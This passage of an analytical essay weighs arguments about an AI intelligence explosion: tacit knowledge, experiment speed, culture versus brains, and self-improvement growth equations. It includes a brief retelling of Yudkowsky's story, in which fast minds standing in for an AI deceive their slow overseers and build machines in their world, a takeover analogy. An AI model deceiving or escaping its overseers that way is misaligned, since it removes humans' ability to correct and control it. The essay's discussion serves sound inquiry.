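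These experiments modestly support the single-capacity view for subjects whose answers a computer can check. An AI that trained itself to program better would have a fair chance of improving at mathematics as well. There is much less reason to expect gains in subjects that require different reasoning steps or that the model has read little about. The experiments mostly used small models, and several used Alibaba's Qwen models, so the results may partly reflect how Alibaba trained those models. *Breaking Barriers* found that larger models did not generalise better than smaller ones, but the largest commercial models are far bigger than any in these studies.

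### A small reasoner that looks things up

In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, proposed building a "cognitive core", a model with perhaps a billion parameters that lacks most encyclopedic knowledge but can still think. It might not store the date of William the Conqueror's death, but it would recognise the name and look the date up. Karpathy also suspects that current models rely too much on memory, so having less might improve their reasoning.

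At 2 bits per parameter, such a model could still store 250 megabytes of facts in its billion parameters. Li estimates that it would score about 48 points lower on obscure facts than a model a thousand times its size. But a search engine could supply most of those facts one at a time, and Li cites work in which searching succeeds on unpopular facts that models fail to recall.

Searching works less well when a problem requires combining several facts and nobody has said which ones. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress cuts off blood flow to the fingers. Some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others reported that patients with Raynaud's tend to have viscous blood. The two sets of papers did not refer to each other, so a search for Raynaud's treatments would not have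 turned up fish oil. Someone who knew both facts could notice the connection, but someone who knew neither would first have to think of looking up blood viscosity.

If 10,000 facts might bear on a problem, there are about 50 million possible connections between pairs of them and 167 billion among sets of three. A mind that has learned the facts does not check every pair, but learning has linked related ideas, so one can bring another to mind. A searcher must instead choose each query, and choosing well takes some knowledge of the field.

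Small failures also add up. Suppose a problem requires 20 facts, and for each one a reasoner has a 95% chance of realising that it is needed and finding it. If these chances are independent, the reasoner gets all 20 only 36% of the time. Memory fails too, but it is probably more reliable than searching for facts that an expert uses every day, and probably less reliable for obscure ones.

A fast machine could overcome much of this by running thousands of searches and keeping the results available while it reasons. Swanson later helped to develop software that looks for missing links between sets of papers. A poor memory may then slow the machine without stopping it, provided that it has enough knowledge to recognise a useful fact. Nobody seems to have established how much knowledge that takes. A fair test would give a small reasoning model and a large, knowledgeable model the same library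 and the same research problems, then compare their answers and the time they needed.

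## Why fast reasoning does not supply know-how, and the replies

A machine can look up only what someone has recorded. Some critics of the intelligence explosion argue that people have never written down much of what makes them capable, and that a machine would have to learn it slowly however fast it could think. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Acting well in the world takes many particular facts as well as general principles.
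2. Nobody has written many of these facts down, and many others are still unknown to everyone.
3. A mind can learn such facts only through observation and practice.
4. Observation and practice take time, and faster thinking does not shorten it.
5. So even a very fast thinker will gain much of its ability at the pace of the world around it.

A machine that had to learn this way could still become far more capable than people, but in many fields it would need years rather than days. The argument therefore counts against an intelligence explosion that takes weeks or hours, as Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, but much less against one that takes decades, which Chalmers allowed.

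### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the usual term for unwritten know-how, tacit knowledge, and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and at twice the speed, the same tilt requires a turn a quarter as sharp. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not help a beginner stay upright.

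Scientists depend on tacit knowledge too. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to copy the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The design was in print, but Collins found that nobody had built a working laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had personal contact with someone who had already built one. Advice from go-betweens who had not built one was never enough, and some laboratories failed even with good advice.

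One reason was that the leads between a capacitor and the laser's electrodes had to be short, but at first even successful builders did not know this mattered. People who copied the layout of a working laser got short leads by accident. The requirement was simple enough for anyone to write down once they knew it was important, but a laser has hundreds of features, and the builders could not tell which of them to mention.

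Vinding thinks the whole economy runs on knowledge of this kind. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI scenarios* quotes a passage in which Vinding gives the examples of turning the right knobs on an oil rig and reading people's faces. Vinding argues that nobody could deduce most of this knowledge from a few simple principles, and that people acquire it by repeated trial and error. An AI that wanted to expand the economy would have to work with this knowledge.

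John Salvatier makes a similar point about carpentry in *Reality has a surprising amount of detail*. A basement staircase looks simple until someone tries to build one and finds that every cut and bracket raises questions they had not thought of. The example goes a little further than Polanyi's bicycle, because the beginner doesn't notice that anything is missing.

Tacit knowledge is easier to get than knowledge that nobody has. A machine could film, question or hire an oil worker. It could not learn how to stop cells from ageing in these ways, because no one knows how to do it.

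### Thinkism and the pace of experiments

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, focused on knowledge that nobody has. In the post *Thinkism* on his blog The Technium, he used that word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He criticized a scenario in which a new superhuman AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours, solves protein folding in a few hours more, and emails rush orders to laboratories. Two days later, a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny device, which can build more advanced ones.

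Kelly replied that the scenario confuses intelligence with work. Nobody could discover how the body works just by reading all the existing papers and thinking hard about them, because the papers lack the necessary data. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and researchers have to check a simulated cell against real cells, which live at their own pace. Kelly still expected AI to speed up science significantly, but not overnight.

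AlphaFold has since made the part about protein folding look less far-fetched. It depended on decades of laboratory results, which supports Kelly's point that data are needed, but its success also shows how much a machine can do with existing data.

In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, also on The Technium, Kelly restates the argument and adds that intelligence lacks imagination, intuition and perseverance, which he suggests people could supply. This addition is much weaker, since a machine that never tires should not lack perseverance. The need for data and the time it takes are the stronger part of his case, and simple calculations can show how much each matters.

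Suppose a standard method succeeds 50% of the time, and a researcher suspects that a small change would raise this to 55%. The researcher tries each version n times. If the change makes no difference, the researcher wants no more than a 5% risk of concluding that it does. If it really adds five points, the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this. The usual formula for the number of trials in each group is:

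n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detection. The formula gives about 1,560 trials in each group. Thinking more about the results cannot make up for having run only 100.

A cleverer researcher can sometimes get by with fewer trials, but only by bringing in more information. If something measured beforehand, such as patients' ages, predicts half of the variation in the outcome, roughly half as many trials are enough. Large effects also take far fewer trials to find. Telling a rate of 50% from one of 90% takes only about 17 trials in each group. So the argument is strongest when skill consists of many small improvements, as Hanson thinks it usually does, rather than a few big discoveries.

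Waiting can be costly even when a project needs few trials. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 60 are thought and 40 are waiting for results. A machine that thinks 1,000 times faster finishes the thinking in under an hour and a half, but the project still takes just over 40 days, so it is only about 2.5 times faster. More generally, if waiting takes up a share w of the original time and thinking becomes s times faster, then:

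speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If a fraction w of a project's time is spent waiting, making the reasoning s times faster can never make the whole project more than 1/w times faster, however large s becomes. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. A project that is 1% waiting could become up to 100 times faster, but one that is 90% waiting could become at most 11% faster.

The calculation assumes that thinking faster does not shorten the wait for observations. Most of the replies dispute this or argue that a good thinker needs fewer observations.

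### How much an ideal reasoner could learn from little data

Yudkowsky replies with a 2008 short story, "That Alien Message", in which humans stand for a fast AI and slow aliens stand for us. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker, one each second, and over about six weeks they spell out four million bits. The bits form a picture from a universe with different physics. When a second picture arrives ten years later, it fits the theory scientists have already worked out for the objects in the first. Eventually the humans learn enough to deceive the aliens who sent the pictures and to build tiny machines in the aliens' world. The whole contact lasts three days for the aliens.

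Yudkowsky concludes from the story that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. He writes that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame of a falling apple. One bit of data can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so 20 bits could pick out one theory from about a million. A single webcam image contains millions of bits. Yudkowsky accepts that learning requires observation, but argues that it requires far less than people use.

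But most bits are far less informative than that. In the example of the 50% and 55% success rates, a single result provides on average about 0.007 bits of evidence about which rate is true, so even an ideal reasoner needs around 140 results to double the odds in favour of the right answer.

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, examined the apple in detail. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds that would move each of them about a nanometre, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. A webcam would therefore show two objects that fall side by side and do not seem to attract each other at all. More frames would hardly help, since after the first twenty or so the next one looks much as expected. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects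 in a laboratory, he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

titotal's post opens with a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and invites readers to look for general relativity in them. Near the end, titotal reveals that both are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be one hypothesis among others, and perhaps not the leading one. This claim is easier to defend, because a mind that tried out short equations might list general relativity before seeing any evidence for it. But a list that includes the right theory is of little use to an engineer who doesn't know which one is true. Even the scientists in the story get more pictures, and they later read the aliens' own physics papers, which report the results of experiments.

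A better reasoner would need fewer observations than people do, perhaps far fewer. It would still need observations whose results depend on the fact it is trying to learn, and making those sometimes requires building special equipment.

In *Does Reality Have a Surprising Lack of Detail?*, Rao questions whether the world contains so many separate facts. Rao's example is an elaborate animation generated by code short enough to fit in a tweet. If the world is like that, someone who finds the short rule can work out the details. This is a fair point about physics, but no one can work out from physics which way a valve turns on a particular oil rig, or which side of the road people drive on, because those facts depend on history. Many such facts can be learned at a glance, though, so collecting a lot of them need not take long.

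### Old evidence and better experiments

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that people often fail to use what they already know. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had what they needed to make hot-air balloons, but as far as anyone knows, nobody flew one until 1783. People had lenses for more than two thousand years before they built good microscopes. In a more recent case, both halves of the idea were already in print when Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome.

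These cases show that some discoveries can be made by thinking, without a new experiment. They don't show how many, because nobody counts the times when a clever person combined known facts and got the wrong answer. For example, intelligent people with plenty of time to think defended the theory of the classical elements, which *Think Twice* itself mentions survived for thousands of years.

*Think Twice* also lists ways to speed up the experiments themselves, by making each one faster, using less material, running many at once and choosing better ones. It describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at the same time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. At 1,536 trials a round, the 3,120 trials needed to tell 50% from 55% would take three rounds.

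Choosing experiments well can save even more. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium. Testing them one by one could take 999 tests. A cleverer chemist could number the compounds with ten binary digits and prepare ten mixtures, the first containing every compound whose first digit is 1, the second containing every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. If a mixture kills the bacterium, the matching digit of the active compound's number is 1; otherwise it is 0. Ten tests therefore identify the compound, as long as the other compounds do not interfere. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand, as the cleverer chemist does here.

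This undermines the claim that faster thinking cannot shorten the time observation takes. If the 40 days of waiting in the earlier example were spent on 20 two-day tests, and a machine worked out how to run them all at once, the project would take just over two days, a speedup of almost 50 times instead of 2.5.

But the bacteria still need their two days to grow. An experimenter also can't run tests at the same time if each depends on the result of the last, so ten month-long rounds take ten months. The hardest cases are those where the result itself is slow to appear, such as whether a drug lets people live to 120. Researchers can look for an early sign that predicts the final result, but someone has to wait for that result at least once to check that the sign predicts it.

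Simulation could remove the waiting wherever people already know the rules, as AlphaGo Zero showed for Go. *Think Twice* accepts that physical experiments have to confirm a model, but replies that once they have confirmed part of it, a machine can reuse that part at any speed, much as engineers now design bridges by calculation. Each part of the world therefore requires slow experiments only once. Kelly's objection then applies only to the time those experiments take, which is short for bridges but still very long for the human body.

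### Tacit knowledge as pattern recognition

Sotala calls Vinding's case compelling but thinks progress in AI has weakened it. Sotala thinks tacit knowledge is essentially pattern recognition, which machines learn from data. Vinding had given reading faces as an example of unwritten skill, but by 2017 computers were outperforming people at recognising faces and catching up at reading emotions. DeepMind's software had also improved power-usage efficiency by 15% at Google's data centres, which engineers had already heavily optimised.

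The reply targets the premise that much know-how is missing from the record. Nobody has to put a skill into words if cameras and sensors can capture what skilled people do and what happens next. A machine could even have discovered that the TEA laser needed short wires by comparing enough working and failed copies. Once one machine has learned a skill, its owner can copy the skill to every other machine, whereas each laboratory Collins studied had to learn from someone who had already succeeded.

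Collecting the data still takes time, especially for rare events. Sotala cites a rule of thumb from 2016 that a system needs at least 10 million labelled examples to match people at a task. If an oil rig had one serious fault a month, 1,000 rigs would take more than 800 years to produce that many. The figure is out of date, because models that have already learned from a great deal of other data now need far fewer examples of a new task. But although sensors will quickly capture what workers do on an ordinary day, they will still take much longer to capture what an experienced worker does in an emergency.

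Somebody also has to install the sensors. Sotala expected businesses to do this over several decades, before AI reached human level, so that by then little know-how would exist only in people's heads. But language models learned mostly from text, and became good at reasoning and programming while most workplaces still had few such sensors. If AI reaches human level sooner than Sotala assumed, it will have more know-how left to collect.

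### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in the summer of 2025 that tested whether AI could give people practical skills they lacked. The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a set of biology tasks without a teacher. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best language models of the time.

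Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. The models had done very well on written biology tests, so the result fits the view that knowledge in text does not readily turn into laboratory skill.

It is weak evidence, though, because so few people in either group finished. By the formula above, detecting even a doubling from 6.6% would take about 320 people in each group. But at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the group with language models got through. Their pooled estimate is that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

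A lack of tacit knowledge was probably not the only obstacle. For one of the harder tasks, the models often recommended the wrong materials, which is an error about documented facts. Novices may also have been unable to recognise a bad answer.

One result counts against the know-how argument. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but 55% of those with only the internet managed it, as did 69% of those who also had language models. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Video seems to convey a lot of know-how that text cannot, at least to people who are free to practise as often as they like.

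The trial measured how well models could advise beginners, not how fast a machine with its own cameras and robot arms would learn. It also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are much more capable.

### The dispute over an enzyme

A discovery announced in September 2026 shows how much a machine can find in old data. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that its Claude model, given only high-level direction by scientists, found an unusual arrangement of genes. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, as an odd repeating pattern in DNA, and later turned it into a tool for editing genes.

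The model searched existing databases of genetic sequences, which double in size every four years. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that such searches usually end with an expert looking through the results for anything strange, and that there are too few experts to keep up. According to Anthropic's figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 copies of the model worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. One copy noticed a row of repeats beside one of these genes. Anthropic says an expert would have needed weeks or months for the same work.

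If every copy ran the whole time, the total was almost 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. The advantage seems to have come from running many copies at once, since each copy was probably slower than an expert.

Scientists then looked for signs that the repeats do anything. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* explains that the first evidence came from data other researchers published in 2022, which showed that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules. Anthropic's staff confirmed this in their own laboratory, but they have not shown that the enzyme is active or what the system is for. The search took less than a day, but determining what it found still requires experiments, all of which people carry out.

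Within days, the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre said he had made the discovery first. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes him calling it "essentially the same finding" as in his unpublished research at the University of Copenhagen. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, in Russian, reports that Mestre had studied these enzymes for four years and uploaded drafts of his thesis to Claude. He worries that Anthropic used the drafts to train later models. Anthropic denies training Claude on users' conversations and says it knows of no earlier publication that describes the system.

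If Mestre's suspicion is right, the 21 hours depended partly on four years of someone else's work, and the model did less of the discovering than it appears. Outsiders cannot easily check this. But The Insider also reports that Mestre's group identified the RNA molecules from the same 2022 data, so either way, an important part of the discovery was available in measurements that other people had already made and had not fully used. This is good evidence for the reply about old data, but much weaker evidence about how fast an AI could learn things nobody has measured.

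### Mathematics

If slow observation is what holds AI back, progress should be much faster in mathematics than in biology, because checking a proof doesn't require waiting for cells to grow. So far it has been faster. Scripps News says language models have already dramatically changed mathematics and programming, while their effect on biology is still largely a bet by AI executives. It also mentions OpenAI's claim to have solved a longstanding, high-profile mathematical problem, which set off a similar argument about originality.

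The comparison is not a clean test. Computers can check many answers in mathematics, so the field needs no laboratory and is also unusually easy to train on. The speed of progress in mathematics cannot show which of these two advantages matters more.

It does suggest that tacit knowledge is not much of a barrier when practice is fast. Mathematicians have plenty of it, such as a hard-to-explain sense of which approaches are worth trying. Models seem to have acquired enough of that judgement to solve difficult problems, partly by reading proofs and partly by trial and error. Learning to run an oil rig also requires judgement and trial and error, but each trial takes longer and a bad mistake can destroy the rig.

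## Individual brains and accumulated culture in human success

People learn most of their know-how from other people, who learned much of it from earlier generations. Chimpanzees pass on far less and also have smaller brains. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, have walked on the Moon, and each side of the dispute thinks this difference supports its view.

On the single-capacity view, a modest change in brains made humans vastly more powerful, so a further change, this time in a machine, could have a similar effect. On the many-stocks view, the change in brains mattered because it let people accumulate and share knowledge, and a lone human without that knowledge achieves little.

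### What the growth of the brain suggests

Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky thinks size alone explains little of the gap in intelligence between the two species. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, so if a bigger ape brain had been enough, humans would probably have appeared much sooner. He attributes most of the gap to better algorithms for processing information.

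He also finds it significant that the brain grew at all, since it uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let the brain do the same thinking with less tissue, and more thinking were hardly worth having, natural selection would shrink the brain to save energy. Instead, our ancestors' brains kept growing, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists know a similar effect from lighting. When light gets cheaper, people sometimes use so much more that they spend more on it in total.

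This argument counts against the idea that each gain in intelligence is far harder to achieve than the last. But it does not show what our ancestors used the extra thinking for. If their groups had more and more worth learning, a bigger brain may have been worth having because it could learn more of it, in which case the rising returns came partly from culture.

### Steps that happen only once

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that two steps from nothing to something separate humans from chimpanzees. Humans gained symbolic language, which lets them represent knowledge and build on it, and technology that each generation improves. A species can go from having no physics to having physics only once, and later gains, such as slightly better predictions of the planets' positions, are small in comparison.

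In a passage that Sotala quotes, Vinding compares a tribe of thirty humans with thirty chimpanzees and concludes that the humans would have about as little control over the Earth as the chimpanzees. Humans gained control only when millions of people could combine what they knew.

Our species is at least 200,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Early humans presumably could have learned mathematics if someone had taught them. Nearly all the growth in human power therefore happened while the brain stayed roughly the same, which supports the view that the growth came mainly from accumulated culture.

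The big steps may not be over. Controlled nuclear reactions also went from nothing to something in 1942, long after people had language and improving tools. From a distance, the printing press looks like a mere improvement on writing. Yudkowsky asks why such large gains followed it if the ability to accumulate knowledge was a single threshold that people had already crossed.

### Children and apes on the same tests

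In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested whether humans start out with more general intelligence than apes or with a special talent for learning from others. They gave the same 16 tasks to German children and to apes living in sanctuaries and a care centre. The physical tasks, such as following a hidden reward as it moved, involved space, quantities and causes. The social tasks included learning from a demonstration and working out what someone was trying to do. Testing took three to five hours per participant, spread over several days.

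| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 105 | 106 | 32 |
| Average age in years | 2.5 | 10 | 6 |
| Correct on physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Correct on social tasks | 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

The children led the chimpanzees only in the social domain. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led in both domains. The chimpanzees were better at adding quantities and at using a stick to reach a reward, though the children were better at several tasks that required judging causes before acting.

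However, the study compared toddlers with much older apes. Herrmann and colleagues chose children of this age because writing and schooling had not yet influenced them, but the children's brains also had many years left to develop. Adult humans' lead over apes in physical reasoning could come from that development, from culture or from both. The social tasks may also have been easier for the children because the experimenters were human, although the apes had grown up in close contact with people.

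It is also unclear how well such tests detect general intelligence. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens do about as well as great apes, though their brains are a small fraction of the size. Either brain size is a poor guide to ability, or the tests miss some of the abilities a large brain provides.

### Explorers, poisonous food and lost tools

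The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has collected cases in which intelligent people failed for lack of local knowledge. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* retells one of them, Robert Burke's 1860 expedition to cross Australia, which advanced technology and long exposure to the desert could not save. On the way back from the north, Burke and his companions ran short of food at Cooper Creek, where the local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from a fern called nardoo. They then prepared nardoo themselves, probably without the steps that make it safe, and grew weaker even when they had plenty to eat. Burke and his deputy, William Wills, starved, but John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

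Sir John Franklin's naval expedition had a similar fate in the 1840s. Ice trapped its ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and all 129 men died in a region where Inuit families had raised children for generations. Roald Amundsen survived two winters on the same island starting in 1903, and learned from the Inuit how to dress in skins and travel by dog sled.

Neither case is a controlled experiment. Franklin had far more men to feed than a normal Inuit band did, and many of them were probably ill. Henrich also chose cases that ended badly. Still, the two cases show that people with modern brains can starve among food that others know how to find and prepare.

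Intelligence can sometimes do harm. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* gives Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible, but people cannot taste the small amounts of cyanide that cause serious illness over years. A clever cook might drop a tedious step, notice nothing wrong and slowly poison the family. The cook would do better to trust tradition, at least until someone can measure cyanide. A chemist with the right equipment could find out in a day which steps matter, so the example applies less to a machine that has a laboratory.

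Henrich's best-known case of lost technology is Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, several thousand people lived there with a very simple set of tools. Their ancestors had made bone tools and eaten fish, but the Tasmanians had stopped doing both.

Henrich explained this with a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few turn out better by luck or insight. From one generation to the next,

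change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α measures how far a typical copy falls short, β how much the copies vary, and N is the number of learners. If α is 8 times β, average skill rises in groups of more than about 1,700 learners and falls in smaller ones. Harder skills have a larger α, so a small, isolated population loses them first.

Other anthropologists dispute the case. The Tasmanians may have had good reasons to stop fishing, and elsewhere larger populations do not always have more complex tools. The model also gives little reason to expect machines to lose skills in this way. A computer can copy a program exactly, which makes α zero, so even a single project could keep everything it had learned.

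### Intelligence and "techne"

Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology. The chimpanzee comparison mixes the two together. Burke was as intelligent at Cooper Creek as he had been in Melbourne, but at Cooper Creek he had less techne than the people around him.

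They argue that human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while human techne has improved considerably and varies more from person to person. They infer that if machines overtook human techne, the transition would probably be prolonged rather than explosive, and that human organisations could therefore control AI.

Inferring slow machine progress from the variation in human ability requires an assumption about how fast machines cross the human range. Chess offers some support for a slow crossing. In Vinding's figures, a novice has an Elo rating of about 800, the best human rating ever is 2882, and perfect play might reach about 3600. The human range is much wider than the gap between the best human and perfect play. Computers could beat novices in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, after a millionfold increase in computing power.

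Machines took four decades to cross the human range in chess, but AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to surpassing every human at Go in days. The chess timeline mostly reflects how quickly people built better computers and programs, and an intelligence explosion would change that pace. A wide range of human ability gives people more warning only if machines cross it slowly, and whether they would is in dispute.

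### Chollet's essay and two replies

In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), Chollet argued that most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. He compared improving the brain alone to speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory, which does not raise output. His evidence included children who grow up without human company and never learn to speak, and people with extremely high IQs, who do not have correspondingly extreme power over the world. He concluded that civilisation as a whole improves itself, but no single mind will do so on its own.

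Yudkowsky answered Chollet almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). On the isolated children, he pointed out that human children have always grown up around other humans, so brain development could evolve to depend on their presence. Similarly, the visual cortex needs light in childhood to develop properly, though much of its design is genetic. The cases of isolated children therefore show that a human brain needs culture, but not how much of an adult's ability is contained in that culture.

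He responds to the point about high IQs by arguing that humans are too alike to show what a different kind of mind could do. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, so natural selection could hardly build up such an ability until nearly everyone had the genes. Even the greatest geniuses therefore have the same basic mental machinery as other people. Chollet's reasoning would also allow someone who had met only the cleverest chimpanzees to conclude, wrongly, that no primate would ever build a rocket.

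This is a good reply to the claim that a far better mind would achieve little, but it does not show that such a mind would achieve a lot. One of Yudkowsky's examples even supports Chollet. Yudkowsky writes that a person in 1517 could look at the design of an air conditioner and not see that it would cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. People in 1517 had the same brains as people today but lacked this knowledge.

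Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagree about how civilisation has progressed. Chollet thinks scientific progress has been roughly linear, and Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has grown exponentially. In a 2017 blog post, the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts Chollet's point that intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals changed history. But he thinks science has been accelerating, because scientists use its results to make further progress, a process that doesn't require their brains to change. For example, physics improves computers, and computers help physicists.

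### Whether culture needs a general capacity

The evidence so far can be arranged by brain and by culture:

| | Little accumulated culture | Rich accumulated culture |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee brain | Wild chimpanzees | Apes that grow up among people |
| Human brain | Early humans | Modern societies |

Only the last combination has produced rockets. That result depended on both the brain and the culture, much as a field's area depends on both its length and its width, so asking which deserves more credit makes little sense. An intelligence explosion concerns a fifth case, a mind better than a human one with access to a rich culture, and there is no historical example of it.

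Yudkowsky illustrates the top right-hand cell with a thought experiment. He argues that even if a device could pass skills directly from one chimpanzee to another, chimpanzees would not understand linear algebra in a million years. On this view, culture accumulates only among minds already able to grasp it.

That ability need not be a single one. Vinding lists three main differences between individual humans and chimpanzees: humans can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from others, and cooperate more within their groups. His *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”* addresses the suggestion that a species gets all the benefits of culture once it passes a threshold of intelligence. He replies that people benefit from culture to very different degrees, and that the abilities involved vary along many dimensions.

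A study of orangutans suggests that learning from others and reasoning for oneself are at least connected. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared zoo orangutans from Sumatra, whose wild relatives are sociable, with more solitary Bornean ones. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems alone. This fits the idea that when evolution improves social learning, it improves individual learning too, though two species can differ for many other reasons.

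Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people and simple computer "bots" build virtual artefacts, alone or in groups. Human reasoning contributed a great deal to the innovations, but groups still produced more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time. Neither reasoning nor sharing alone explains the results.

### What an AI inherits, and what copies can share

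The mathematician Vadim Kosoy, commenting on Sotala's post, notes that an AI, unlike Vinding's tribe of thirty, will have humanity's accumulated knowledge from the beginning. The more of human power comes from culture, the more of that power a machine can get by learning what people have recorded. The lone human who achieves little is therefore a poor model for a machine trained on much of what people have written. The machine still lacks unwritten know-how, but each person or company competing with it also has only some of that know-how.

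But access to another culture does not always lead to learning. *Disequilibrium, Adaptation, and the Norse Settlement of Greenland* describes how the medieval Norse in Greenland traded with the Inuit and acquired some of their hunting gear, but never adopted harpoons. They may have lacked the surrounding skills, or they may not have wanted to live like the Inuit. An AI would have less trouble with unwillingness than with missing skills.

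Copies of an AI could also share what they learn far better than people do. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online with help from four strong players. MIRI's reply to Chollet cites the game as evidence that human brains work together badly because speech carries so little information between them. But the game shows this only for a crowd choosing moves by vote, and a good research team doesn't work that way.

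The engineer J. Storrs Hall thought fast communication could make a community of AIs grow explosively even if no single member did. In the scenario Sotala quotes, the community grows from the equivalent of 30,000 humans to about 5 billion in ten years, doubling roughly every seven months.

It is uncertain how much minds would gain by sharing their thinking better than humans do. Yudkowsky gives an argument against his own side, which a simple calculation can illustrate. A hundred million minds that share nothing achieve only what one of them can. If they pooled 1% of their thinking, they would have the equivalent of a million minds working together, compared with only a thousand for a thousand minds that pooled everything. The first 1% of sharing could therefore matter more than the other 99%, and humans already have it. But if a machine can be copied, the number of minds pooling everything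 could grow well beyond a thousand.

The benefit of larger numbers is also limited. If copying in Henrich's model is exact on average but the copies still vary, N learners gain β(0.577 + ln N) in each round, so a thousand learners gain only about 2.6 times as much per round as ten. Derex and Boyd also found that groups did best when they were large but only partially connected. One likely reason is that people who all see the same solution tend to settle on it too early, while separate groups find different solutions and can later combine them.

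*The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) traces human culture to a similar arrangement among hunter-gatherers, who live in small camps but often move between them. AI copies that shared every thought immediately would lose the advantage of this partial separation. Their owner could restore it by keeping some of them apart for a while, which would cause only a short delay.

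## How self-improvement proceeds with one capacity and with many stocks

An AI that starts with most of what people have recorded still has to improve itself before an intelligence explosion can happen. How fast it improves depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next, which Yudkowsky calls the return on cognitive reinvestment. Some fairly simple equations show what each view of intelligence implies about this loop, and economists have recently tried to estimate the numbers in them.

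### Growth with a single capacity

If intelligence is a single quantity I, a mind that improves itself might follow this equation:

dI/dt = c·I^k

Here t is time, and dI/dt is how fast I is rising. The constant c sets the overall pace, which might depend on how many computers the project has. The exponent k measures the returns to cognitive investment. If k is 0, a mind that becomes twice as good improves no faster than before. If k is 1, it improves twice as fast, and if k is 1.2, about 2.3 times as fast.

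The table shows three minds that start at I = 1 and differ only in k. It gives time as ct so that it applies to both fast and slow projects. If c is 1 per year, ct = 5 means five years.

| ct | k = 0.8 | k = 1 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2.5 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | no limit |

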